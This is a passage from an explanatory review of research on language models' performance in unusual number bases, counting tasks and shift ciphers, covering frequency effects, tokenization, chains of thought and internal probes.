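| Sums, direct answer | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
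| Sums, step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Step by step, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 could count in base 9 but could not reliably add in it, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of its difficulty with addition. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 were nearly perfect in base 10 when they answered directly, but none of them got more than a third of the sums right in any other base. Their failures are harder to interpret because they often made counting errors too. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly named the next number in base 11 only 56% of the time.

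Base 9 could be difficult for GPT-4 because it is rare or because it differs from base 10. Bases 8 and 16 help separate these explanations because they are further from 10 than 9 and 11 are, but programmers use base 8 for file permissions and base 16 for colours and memory addresses. GPT-4 did much better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, whether it answered directly or step by step. It should have done better in 9 and 11 if closeness to base 10 were what mattered. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to how common bases 8 and 16 are, although they did not count them in a corpus.

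The same researchers built counterfactual versions of ten other tasks, and the models generally did worse on these too. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when the prompt told it to number list items from 1 instead of 0. It correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time, but only 54% when the knights and bishops had swapped places, where guessing would give 50%. Closeness to the standard version did seem to matter for guitar chords. Of the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best with the popular "drop D", but its accuracy on the less common ones mostly fell as they got further from standard tuning.

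Some of what the models had learned evidently transferred to the unusual conditions, and Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the models only recite. Most scores in those conditions were better than chance, and performance in the usual and unusual conditions tended to rise and fall together.

### Whether unfamiliar bases are simply harder

Unfamiliar bases differ only slightly in difficulty from base 10, so this probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 did badly in them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and that sums run to three digits slightly more often in base 9. If all last digits are equally likely, the chance of a carry from the last place is (*b* − 1)/(2*b*), which is 44% in base 8, 45% in base 10 and 47% in base 16.

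The order of GPT-4's scores is better evidence that the size of the base doesn't explain them. If difficulty steadily rose or fell with the size of the base, GPT-4's score in base 9 should fall between its scores in bases 8 and 10, but it was lower than both. GPT-4 also did worse in base 11 than in base 10 or 16, although base 16 uses six letters as digits and base 11 uses only one.

The choice of test sums made the unusual bases a little harder, but this cannot account for the gap. Wu and colleagues left out any sum whose answer would look the same in base 10, such as 23 + 14 = 37, so every sum in bases 8 and 9 involved a carry. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carrying. But GPT-4, answering directly, got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including those with carries.

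Further tests weaken the evidence from base 16, because its advantage depended on short numbers and a prompt with few or no examples. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy was 9% in both base 11 and base 16, and 15% in base 9. On two-digit sums, a single worked example lowered its accuracy in bases 11 and 16, the two that use letters as digits, and with 16 examples its accuracy was almost the same in bases 9, 11 and 16.

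The comparison between bases 8 and 9 is much more reliable, because the bases differ by only one and neither uses letters. GPT-4 did better in base 8 at every length and with every number of examples. One worked example raised its accuracy from 60% to 97% in base 8, but only from 39% to 48% in base 9. GPT-4 seems to have already learned a good method for base 8, which one example was enough to elicit. In base 9, 16 examples raised accuracy to 88%, but the gains were shrinking by then, so Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would have closed the gap.

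McCoy and colleagues found a similar contrast within base 10. They asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use. The two calculations have the same steps and are about equally hard, but GPT-4 got 33% of the answers right with the Celsius formula and none with the other.

The temperature-conversion comparison avoids the problem of unfamiliar notation, but GPT-4 could have remembered some of the answers without using the formula, because many web pages list temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, its accuracy would depend on how often the answers appear in training data as well as how often the procedure does. Recall is a less likely explanation for the number-base results, because tables of sums in base 8 are presumably much rarer than tables of temperatures.

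### Converting between bases

Adding two numbers in base 9 does not require base 10. Converting between the bases is a different task. Converting 114 from base 9 to base 10 means multiplying its digits by 81, 9 and 1 and adding the results, which gives 94. Converting back means dividing by 9 repeatedly and keeping the remainders. Dividing 94 by 9 gives 10 with remainder 4, and dividing 10 by 9 gives 1 with remainder 1. The final quotient, 1, followed by the remainders in reverse order, 1 and 4, gives 114.

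A model that can convert between bases can also add in a rare base, such as base 9, by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back. These steps are more familiar than adding directly in the rare base, but there are more of them and so more chances for error. A correct answer therefore does not show whether the model can add in base 9 directly.

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing base conversion directly. In its puzzles, symbols stand for the digits of numbers in another base. Each puzzle gives the base-10 values of a few such numbers, and the model has to work out the value of another. The puzzles covered every base from 4 to 19 except 10. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved them all. GPT-4 failed only in bases 12 and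 16, and only when the symbols were the letters A to D rather than random tokens.

In these results, the models didn't consistently do better on more common bases. Base 16 is one of the two bases GPT-4 missed. GPT-3.5 failed about half of the puzzles, solving bases 7, 9 and 11 in both versions but base 8 in neither. However, each result is a single pass or fail, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

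The puzzles also seem to have a shortcut. Bhattacharya and colleagues print a sample from a related test that gives AB = 51, AC = 57 and DB = 41 and asks for DC. Changing B to C adds 6, so DC must be 47, and the same method works in any base. If the puzzles on bases follow this template, as the study's design implies, a model can solve them without working out the base or converting any numbers.

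### Reasoning models in base 7

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model that did convert. The researchers studied distilled reasoning models, smaller models that learned to reason by imitating the outputs of larger ones, in this case from DeepSeek. On addition in unfamiliar bases, these models usually worked straight through without checking. When the researchers made the reasoning start with "Okay", the models tended to check their steps and try alternatives, and accuracy rose by up to 60%.

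The printed example is 66 + 50 in base 7. (A heading labels it base 12, but the question and answer are both in base 7.) By default, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 116. It correctly found that 6 + 5 leaves 4 and carries 1, but lost the 4 when it wrote out the result. When its response started with "Okay", it converted the numbers to 48 and 35, added them to get 83, and converted the sum back to 146 in base 7. It then added the original numbers directly in base 7 and got the same answer. So in this case the model could apply the rule for base 7, and its default answer was wrong because of a slip.

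A larger comparison also suggests that models can often add in a rare base, but not reliably. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10. Each base had 50 addition and 50 multiplication problems at every length from 1 to 10 digits, and each model attempted every problem 32 times. The base-7 prompt stated the carrying rule, so the test did not require recalling it.

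In base 10, every model solved every addition at least once in its 32 attempts. In base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the three-digit additions on its first attempt but 98% of them within 32 attempts.

Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. The models left an average of 40% of these problems unsolved. A 7-billion-parameter model failed on 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones. The size of the numbers does not explain why base 7 was harder, since a ten-digit number is always below 283 million in base 7 but can be almost 10 billion in base 10.

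Some of these attempts may have failed because Liu and colleagues stopped every attempt at 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, so many probably reached the limit, while base-10 additions averaged 2,702. These two tasks differ in operation as well as base, so the addition results are better evidence about the effect of the base alone. The study shows that a gap between bases can persist after reasoning training, but its models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the strongest models may no longer have one.

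### How training shapes the representation of numbers

Some of base 10's advantage may come from how models represent numbers internally. A model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it uses in its later calculations. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each has its own embedding.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this tokenizer to train models with 300 million parameters on educational web text. They tested whether a linear classifier could use a number's embedding to predict the number's remainder when divided by 2, 3 and so on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, their best model scored 96 for division by 2, 85 for 10, 64 for 5, 35 for 4, and close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9.

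A number's last digit in base *b* is its remainder after division by *b*. The embeddings thus contain the last digit in base 10 in a form that is easy to read, but not the last digit in base 7 or 9, so a model has to calculate that digit to convert 94 to base 9. This matters less for adding within base 9, because the last digit of the written number 57 is 7 whatever the base.

The frequency of numbers alone does not produce this structure. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, and the model's score for division by 10 fell to chance. When they instead swapped numbers between texts, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29. What a model learns about a number therefore depends on the text around it as well as on how often it appears. This is another reason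 to be cautious about Razeghi and colleagues' simple counts of numbers.

Fu and colleagues also trained new models only on six-digit addition in a single base. The classifier could perfectly recover a number's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of models trained in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 from those of models trained in base 15. The training base thus determines which properties of a number are easy to read from its embedding, and a model trained almost entirely in base 10 may have to learn part of the skill again for another base.

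Training in base 16, however, left accuracy at chance for every remainder. Fu and colleagues explain that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, 2 × 5 and 3 × 5, so a model can treat the last digit as two smaller problems. 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and cannot be split this way. Yet GPT-4 added two-digit numbers better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11, so how easily remainders can be read probably doesn't determine how well a model adds in a given base.

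## Counting

Task frequency explains less about performance on counting than on ciphers or number bases. Shift ciphers have 25 variants, which can differ in frequency, but counting the items in a list is the same procedure at any length. Only the answer changes, so output probability, meaning how common the correct number is in text, matters more than task frequency.

A model might miscount because it favours common numbers, because it cannot keep an exact total over a long list, or because its tokenizer obscures the items. There is good evidence for the first two causes, but much less for the third.

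### The pull of common numbers

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in two strings, one of 30 letters and one of 29, and it answered 30 both times.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on lists of every length from 1 to 100, with 30 lists of each length. Some lists repeated a single character, and others consisted of different words. They compared accuracy at each length with how often that number occurs in a billion words of C4. Small numbers are both more common than large ones and easier to count to, so they also compared accuracy with the number's size. The table shows the rank correlations without their signs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

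| | Accuracy and size of the number | Accuracy and frequency of the number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, characters | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Accuracy was more closely related to a number's frequency than to its size every time, though only just for GPT-3.5 counting characters. A second test separated frequency from size better. McCoy and colleagues picked numbers that are at least twice as common as their neighbours, and compared each with the numbers one and two places either side of it, so that the average size was the same. Both models were still much more accurate when the answer was the common number.

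This result shows a bias in GPT-4's answers, not a greater ability to count 30 items than 29. A model that answers 30 whenever it can only roughly estimate the length will be right about lists of 30 and wrong about lists of 29. Accuracy depended little on how common the counted item was, and was even slightly higher for emojis than for letters.

Later models have similar biases, but not always towards the same numbers. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 counted every list of 10 common words correctly, but only 5% of the lists of 11, where its wrong answers tended towards 12. This resembles GPT-4's mistake with 29 letters. But when Llama 3.1 miscounted common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time, and OLMo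 2's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-range numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Much the same numbers are presumably common in all these models' training text, so frequency alone would not produce such different errors.

OLMo's training data is public, so Ait Hou and colleagues could check this directly. In a sample of 50,000 documents, the correlation between a number's frequency and OLMo's accuracy at counting to it was 0.66. For lists of 8 or more items, the correlation was −0.12. Most of the overall relationship therefore seems to come from short lists, which are easy to count and have common numbers as answers. Eight list lengths are too few to rule out an effect of frequency, but the result shows that an effect of size can easily be mistaken for an effect of frequency.

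Later training also affects counting accuracy. Before instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was already 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Afterwards the gap was 77 points, a change that counts of pretraining text would not reflect.

### How far models can count

Short lists show which wrong answers a model tends to give. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how long a list each of 205 models could count. Each model received a row of identical items, usually the letter *a* separated by commas, and had to reply with the exact number. The researchers started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length. They did not let the models run programs, which would have made the task trivial.

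They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it stops giving the exact answer more often than not. To find it, they divide the record of right and wrong answers at every possible point and choose the division that fits best. Suppose a model has answered at *n* lengths, with *c*₁ right answers at the first *k* lengths and *c*₂ at the rest. Its accuracy is then *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* before the division and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*) after it, and the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is

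*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂).

The capacity is the *k* that makes this largest, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ below it. The division must also beat a single constant accuracy by more than ln *n*. If a model is right at 58 of the first 60 lengths and at 2 of the next 20, for example, a division at 60 gives −15.3 and a single accuracy of 75% gives −45.0. The difference of 29.7 is far above ln 80 ≈ 4.4, so the model has a capacity of about 60. Taking the first wrong answer instead would be misleading, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models both with and without reasoning.)

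Every model whose limit could be established eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Accuracy stays close to 100%, then drops abruptly from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth the size of the capacity.

Progress has been slow and uneven. The median rose from 35 for 2023 models to 56 for 2026 models, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold. The 2023 median comes from only four models, though, and from 2024 to 2026 the median doubled, from 27 to 56. Newer models can also do worse. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, to 156. Repeat tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little, but this drop is far too large to be noise.

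Beyond its counting capacity, a model makes two kinds of large error, one of which is giving the same round number for lists of many different lengths. This is consistent with models favoring common numbers, since *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes round numbers among those that dominate pretraining text, but Dai and Fan did not measure how common the numbers were.

In the other kind of error, the answer is off by a round amount. Past its capacity, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. For instance, it answered 197 for a list of 297 when it had to write the number in words. A preference for common answers is a poor explanation, since 197 is not a round number. The model usually had the last digit right, so it had apparently kept part of the total and lost a hundred. The error was about as common when the model answered in words or in separate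 digits, so it does not arise in writing down the result. Dai and Fan could not rule out that it arises in the model's reasoning.

### Symbols and separators

A model with a fully general method of counting would count equally well whatever the items looked like. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 formats, changing either the repeated symbol or the separator between items. The table gives the capacities of six of these models in four formats.

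| | *a* with commas | Greek *α* with commas | *a* with spaces | *a* with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 59 | 50 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs. Familiarity with the separator doesn't seem to be enough to explain this gap. People almost never separate items with section signs, yet using them made almost no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. And 15 of the 16 models did worse with spaces than with commas, although spaces are the most common separator. Familiarity may still play a part, since long rows of a single letter are rare with any separator, but nobody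 has counted how often these formats appear in a training corpus.

Capacity varied much more between models than between formats. Dai and Fan attributed 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity to the model, 6% to the format, and 18% to noise and to formats affecting models differently. The model's share has a wide margin of error (50 to 88%) and depends on which models one compares. Among six open models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the format for 30%. So some models count much further than others in nearly any format, but a capacity measured in one format can be badly wrong for another.

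### Tokenization

Tokenization is a popular explanation for counting errors, and it makes sense for letters within a word, since a token does not spell out its letters. But the information may be present even in this case. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models represent the number of letters in their early layers and suppress it in later ones.

Items in a list are usually visible as separate tokens, and the evidence is against tokenization as the main cause of counting errors. Ait Hou and colleagues replaced common words with random strings of consonants and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item. Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 7 to 24 percentage points, when it should have fallen if extra tokens made counting harder. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. Across the 16 models of Dai and Fan, the number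 of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within each model. It explained 20% among the six open models, but in the opposite direction to the one the tokenization explanation predicts, since the format with spaces took half as many tokens and gave lower capacities.

### Why writing out the steps rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared the capacity of 77 models with and without a chain of thought. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with a chain of thought. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. In 16 cases, the chain of thought reached the limit on answer length before the model clearly lost count. Dai and Fan repeated those tests with a limit four times as high, and the median change moved from zero to one item. Ten of the repeated tests still did not establish where counting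 failed.

Dai and Fan propose that a written total helps only if the model can match it to a point in the list. When adding up a list of different numbers, a model can write the total after each number and find its place again. In a row of identical letters, nothing shows which *a* was number 43, and the model cannot mark its prompt the way a person could tick off letters with a pencil.

Claude Sonnet 5 could count to only 89, but it kept a correct running total through 320 additions and subtractions and followed chains of up to 299 links, in which each word pointed to another. It therefore doesn't have trouble with long procedures or running totals in general. Copying is an intermediate case, because the model can compare its copy with the original as it goes but must still stop at the right point. It copied up to 448 identical items exactly, and beyond that it began to produce too many.

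The results of Ait Hou and colleagues also fit, because their lists contained different words. When they told three models to write out the items before giving the count, accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 words rose to between 97% and 100%. But those lists are much shorter than the ones on which most of Dai and Fan's models failed.

Dai and Fan also examined 697 chains of thought that led to wrong counts. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible steps. In 125, the model numbered the items as it wrote them out but stopped at a round number, and in 96 it kept numbering past the last item. These models were in effect counting their own output, so the bias toward common numbers can return through the chain of thought. Some correct answers also did not follow from the visible steps. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it would settle on 198, and was correct.

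### Counts inside the model

A model that answers wrongly may still encode the right count. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the count from the model's internal numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when their models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted to shuffled counts.

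Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for the point at which models lose the right count. Given the word *apple* ten times, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 8 and the 3-billion-parameter version answered 14. Each *apple* was a single token, so tokenization did not cause the errors. Probes could read the correct count almost perfectly inside both models, but one block of calculations late in the network replaced it with the wrong number. In the smaller model, this block produced 8 for lists of 8 to 15 words. Disabling it changed some of the wrong answers but never gave the right one, so it cannot be the only cause. In the larger model, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words restored the correct answer. The frequency of numbers in training data does not obviously explain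 why two models from the same developer answered 8 and 14.

Such probes might be detecting the length of the prompt instead of the count. If every item is one token, the two rise together, and a model has information about position anyway. Dai and Fan dealt with this by mixing the items to be counted with others, and found that probes could recover the count and the total length separately. In three of the six open models they examined, the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

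They also showed that the models use this information. They copied the internal state at the last few items of one list into another, without changing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then continued from the first list's count, matching it exactly in 10 of 13 cases. Two other models did so in fewer than half.

Once a list exceeded a model's capacity, however, probes could no longer recover the exact count from any layer tested. In early layers the signal still grew with the true count, but more slowly, and in the last layer it fell as the count rose. Errors on short and long lists therefore seem to have different causes. On a short list, the model often has the right count internally but gives another number, sometimes a common one. The model loses the exact total on a long list, and a preference for round numbers affects only which number it gives instead.

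### Number frequency and the internal number line

The frequency of a number may also affect how precisely a model represents it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted 6 million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web text and found that the frequency of a number *n* is roughly proportional to *n*^−0.77. By that rule, 10 is about six times as common as 100.

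Cacioli then measured the distances between numbers inside models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The distances matched differences between the numbers' logarithms much better than differences between the numbers themselves. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200, and the gap between 2 and 3 is about twelve times the gap between 29 and 30. Nouns with similar frequencies showed no comparable pattern, so the frequency of individual tokens is not enough to produce it.

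In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine models trained on four known corpora. Models had less compressed number lines when large numbers were more common in their training corpus, and models with less compressed number lines were better at telling which of two numbers is larger. These are only correlations, because four corpora are a small sample and differ in more than how often large numbers appear.

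Researchers disagree about how much precision models lose. Zhou, Fu and colleagues write in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect how common the numbers are, not their values. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe that recovers the values almost perfectly in several models, though not in OLMo 2. Both findings can hold if an embedding strongly reflects frequency and still contains the exact value. A model may also represent numbers well without using them well. The Mistral model Cacioli tested had the same kind of number line as Llama, but did no better than chance when asked which of two written numbers was larger.

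None of these studies tested counting, and a compressed number line would explain only part of it. Compression could make 29 and 30 easy to confuse, but it would not explain a preference for 30. Under Cacioli's formula, 29 would be slightly more common than 30, so the preference must come from the extra popularity of round numbers, which a smooth curve leaves out. Compression should also make errors gradually more frequent as lists get longer. It does not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 counts almost perfectly up to a certain length and then fails, or why that length falls from 89 to 19 when section signs replace the commas.

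## Recall, error-prone procedure and the pull of likely text

GPT-4's failures on rare shifts show that a model can decode rot-13 but not neighbouring shifts. A model may do well on a common variant because it has a general procedure, because it has learned that particular variant, or because the right answer is easy to guess.

### Four accounts and what they predict

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) distinguishes four accounts of how a model might decode a shift cipher.

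A model that decodes with an exact symbolic procedure, (*x* − *n*) mod 26, should be 100% accurate at every shift.

A model with an error-prone procedure uses the same rule, but each move of one place along the alphabet has some chance of going wrong, so larger shifts are harder. If the model only moves backwards, accuracy should fall steadily from rot-1 to rot-25. If it takes the shorter way round, it can decode rot-25 by moving one place forwards. It then needs only min(*n*, 26 − *n*) moves per letter, and accuracy should be lowest at rot-13.

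A model that relies on recall has learned particular shifts from examples and cannot do the others. It may have memorized letter pairs rather than whole messages. Rot-13 swaps *a* with *n*, *b* with *o* and so on, so a model that knows these 13 pairs can decode any rot-13 message and still be unable to decode rot-12.

Finally, a model may tend to produce likely answers, meaning text that people would plausibly write. Its accuracy then depends more on the message than on the shift.

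| Account | Accuracy across the 25 shifts | Effect of a more likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact procedure | 100% throughout | None |
| Error-prone procedure (shorter way round) | Highest at 1 and 25, lowest at 13 | None |
| Recall | High at 13 and other common shifts, near zero elsewhere | Little |
| Preference for likely answers | Similar throughout | Large |

A model can combine several of these, so the task is to find out how much each contributes.

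### Why a model prefers likely answers

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference for likely answers with Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second is the output probability, which has nothing to do with the message. For a cipher, only one answer fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for all others and the output probability should not matter. But a model that knows the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to wrong candidates, and output probability then helps to decide between them. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually calculate these two factors, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.)

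One test sentence ended "building a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, *owl* becomes *bjy* and *own* becomes *bja*. Suppose that a model gives *owl* 20 times the probability of *own* based on the encoded letters alone, but gives *own* 1,000 times the probability of *owl* based on the rest of the sentence. Together, these favour *own* by 50 to 1. GPT-4 answered *own*. On a set of sentences that each had one word changed in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the expected word more often than the correct one.

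To measure the effect more generally, the researchers compared ordinary sentences with improbable ones, which they made by replacing some words and shuffling the order. GPT-4 was less accurate on the improbable sentences in every task in the table, although the procedure was the same.

| Task | Ordinary sentence as answer | Improbable sequence as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
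| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The result for articles is less certain, because an improbable answer there also comes from an improbable question. But the probability of the question seems to matter less. When GPT-4 encoded text into rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones. The pull towards likely answers also appears in counting, where GPT-4 favours 30 over 29. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), it counted lists of 30 letters correctly 97% of the time and lists of 29 letters 17% of the time.

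Bayes' rule also predicts that the probability of the output will affect a model's answers most on the ciphers it has learned least well. GPT-4's wrong answers on rot-10 fit this prediction well. They differed from the correct answers by an average of 68 single-letter edits, compared with 3 for rot-13, and several were famous quotations. One answer replaced a sentence about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper with the opening of "To be or not to be".

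Other errors came from the wording of the prompt. When decoding rot-2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". The prompt was about ciphers, which made related words more likely. General word frequency cannot explain this mistake, because *decryption* is a much rarer word than *decision*.

An answer can therefore be wrong even when the model assigns it a high probability given the whole prompt. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that this probability often indicates which questions a model will get right, but is a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question is right.

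### Testing the accounts on one task

Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on single words of seven letters and two tokens each. They sorted the words into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigned to them. The most probable group contained words such as *mariner* and *shrines*, and the least probable contained nonsense such as *xcbrouw*. They tested 100 words from each group at all 25 shifts, using four kinds of prompt:

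- a description of the cipher and one decoded example, with no steps;
- the same with a chain of thought that decodes one letter at a time;
- a chain of thought that turns each letter into a number, subtracts the shift and turns the result back into a letter, with the number of every letter given in the prompt;
- an equivalent task with numbers only, in which 5, 6, 13, 11 with a shift of 13 becomes 18, 19, 0, 24.

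Without intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts. Decoding letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%. It was almost perfect at every shift on the number task, which requires the same arithmetic. Converting letters to numbers gave better results than working with letters alone, but accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13. Since GPT-4 could do the arithmetic and the prompt gave the position of every letter, its remaining errors probably arose in converting the letters or putting the word together.

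With the letter-by-letter prompt, accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, which matches an error-prone procedure that moves through the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which matches recall, and was much higher for common words than for nonsense, which matches a preference for likely answers. An exact procedure would have produced none of these patterns. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

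To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several properties of a question together affect the chance *p* of a correct answer:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ log P(input) + β₂ log P(output) + β₃ *F*(*n*) + β₄ *n* + β₅ min(*n*, 26 − *n*)

*F*(*n*) is how often shift *n* occurs in C4, according to counts by McCoy and colleagues. All the predictors except input probability had a statistically significant effect (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵). Rot-13 is so much more common than the other shifts that *F*(*n*) mostly separates 13 from the rest, so the measured effect of frequency would also include the effect of anything else that is special about 13.

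The peak at 13 might come partly from the symmetry of the alphabet. 13 is the only shift that gives the same letter in either direction, so moving in the wrong direction does no harm. Prabhakar and colleagues found that many of the individual letters GPT-4 wrote for rot-20 to rot-23 were what it would have got by moving the right distance in the wrong direction.

### Why the peak at 13 needs recall

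Without recall, a model should decode rot-13 much less accurately than rot-4. If each one-place shift of a letter independently fails 2% of the time, and any failure makes the decoded word wrong, then accuracy falls as the number of shifts grows. A seven-letter word takes 7 × 4 = 28 shifts in rot-4 and 7 × 13 = 91 in rot-13, so the chance of decoding it correctly is 0.98²⁸ ≈ 57% in rot-4 and 0.98⁹¹ ≈ 16% in rot-13.

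GPT-4 decoded 53% of the most probable words in rot-4 and 70% in rot-13. The 2% error rate is only an illustration, but no fixed error rate per move would make rot-13 easier than rot-4, since rot-13 takes more moves.

Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's final answers matched the letters in its chain of thought. In this table, "steps right" means every letter in the chain was correct. Each row covers 100 words.

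| | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable words, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable words, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable words, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable words, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For probable words in rot-13, GPT-4 gave 70 right answers, but only 15 followed from correct steps. The symmetry of rot-13 can't account for the other 55, because symmetry would help by making the steps more accurate, and the steps were fully correct less often in rot-13 (16 words) than in rot-4 (26 words).

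A preference for likely answers explains some of these rescues. If the steps spell *shrinet*, a model that favours real words will write *shrines*. This should work about equally well at any shift. In rot-4, it rescued 34 probable words but only one improbable word. The same preference causes errors when the right answer is nonsense. In rot-4, GPT-4 worked out 21 improbable words correctly and then changed 14 of them.

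The improbable words in rot-13 are the clearest evidence of recall. GPT-4 got 19 of them right after wrong steps, out of 84 words with wrong steps, compared with 1 out of 79 in rot-4. Nobody arrives at a string like *xcbrouw* by guessing what people usually write, so the model must have had some other way of getting from the coded word to the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had two routes in rot-13, one through the written steps and one directly from the input, and that only the first was available in rot-4. (They also write that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but in these four rows that is true only of improbable words in rot-4.)

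When the researchers had GPT-4 write an asterisk instead of each decoded letter in its chain of thought, accuracy fell to about the level without any steps, so writing out the letters helped. But mistakes in the worked example made little difference, even when the example used a shift of 14 instead of the rot-13 described in the prompt. GPT-4 seems to have copied the example's format but decoded the text using what it already knew.

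Later models can make similar mistakes. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* describes GPT-4o's attempt to decode the nonsense words *udnler coptzh* with a shift of 3. The correct answer is *rakibo zlmqwe*. GPT-4o's steps were right, but its final answer was *ranker zlmqwe*. It got the second word right but replaced *rakibo* with a similar English word.

### Tracing answers to training documents

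Accuracy patterns only suggest where an ability comes from. Researchers can look for more direct evidence by estimating which training documents affected a particular answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

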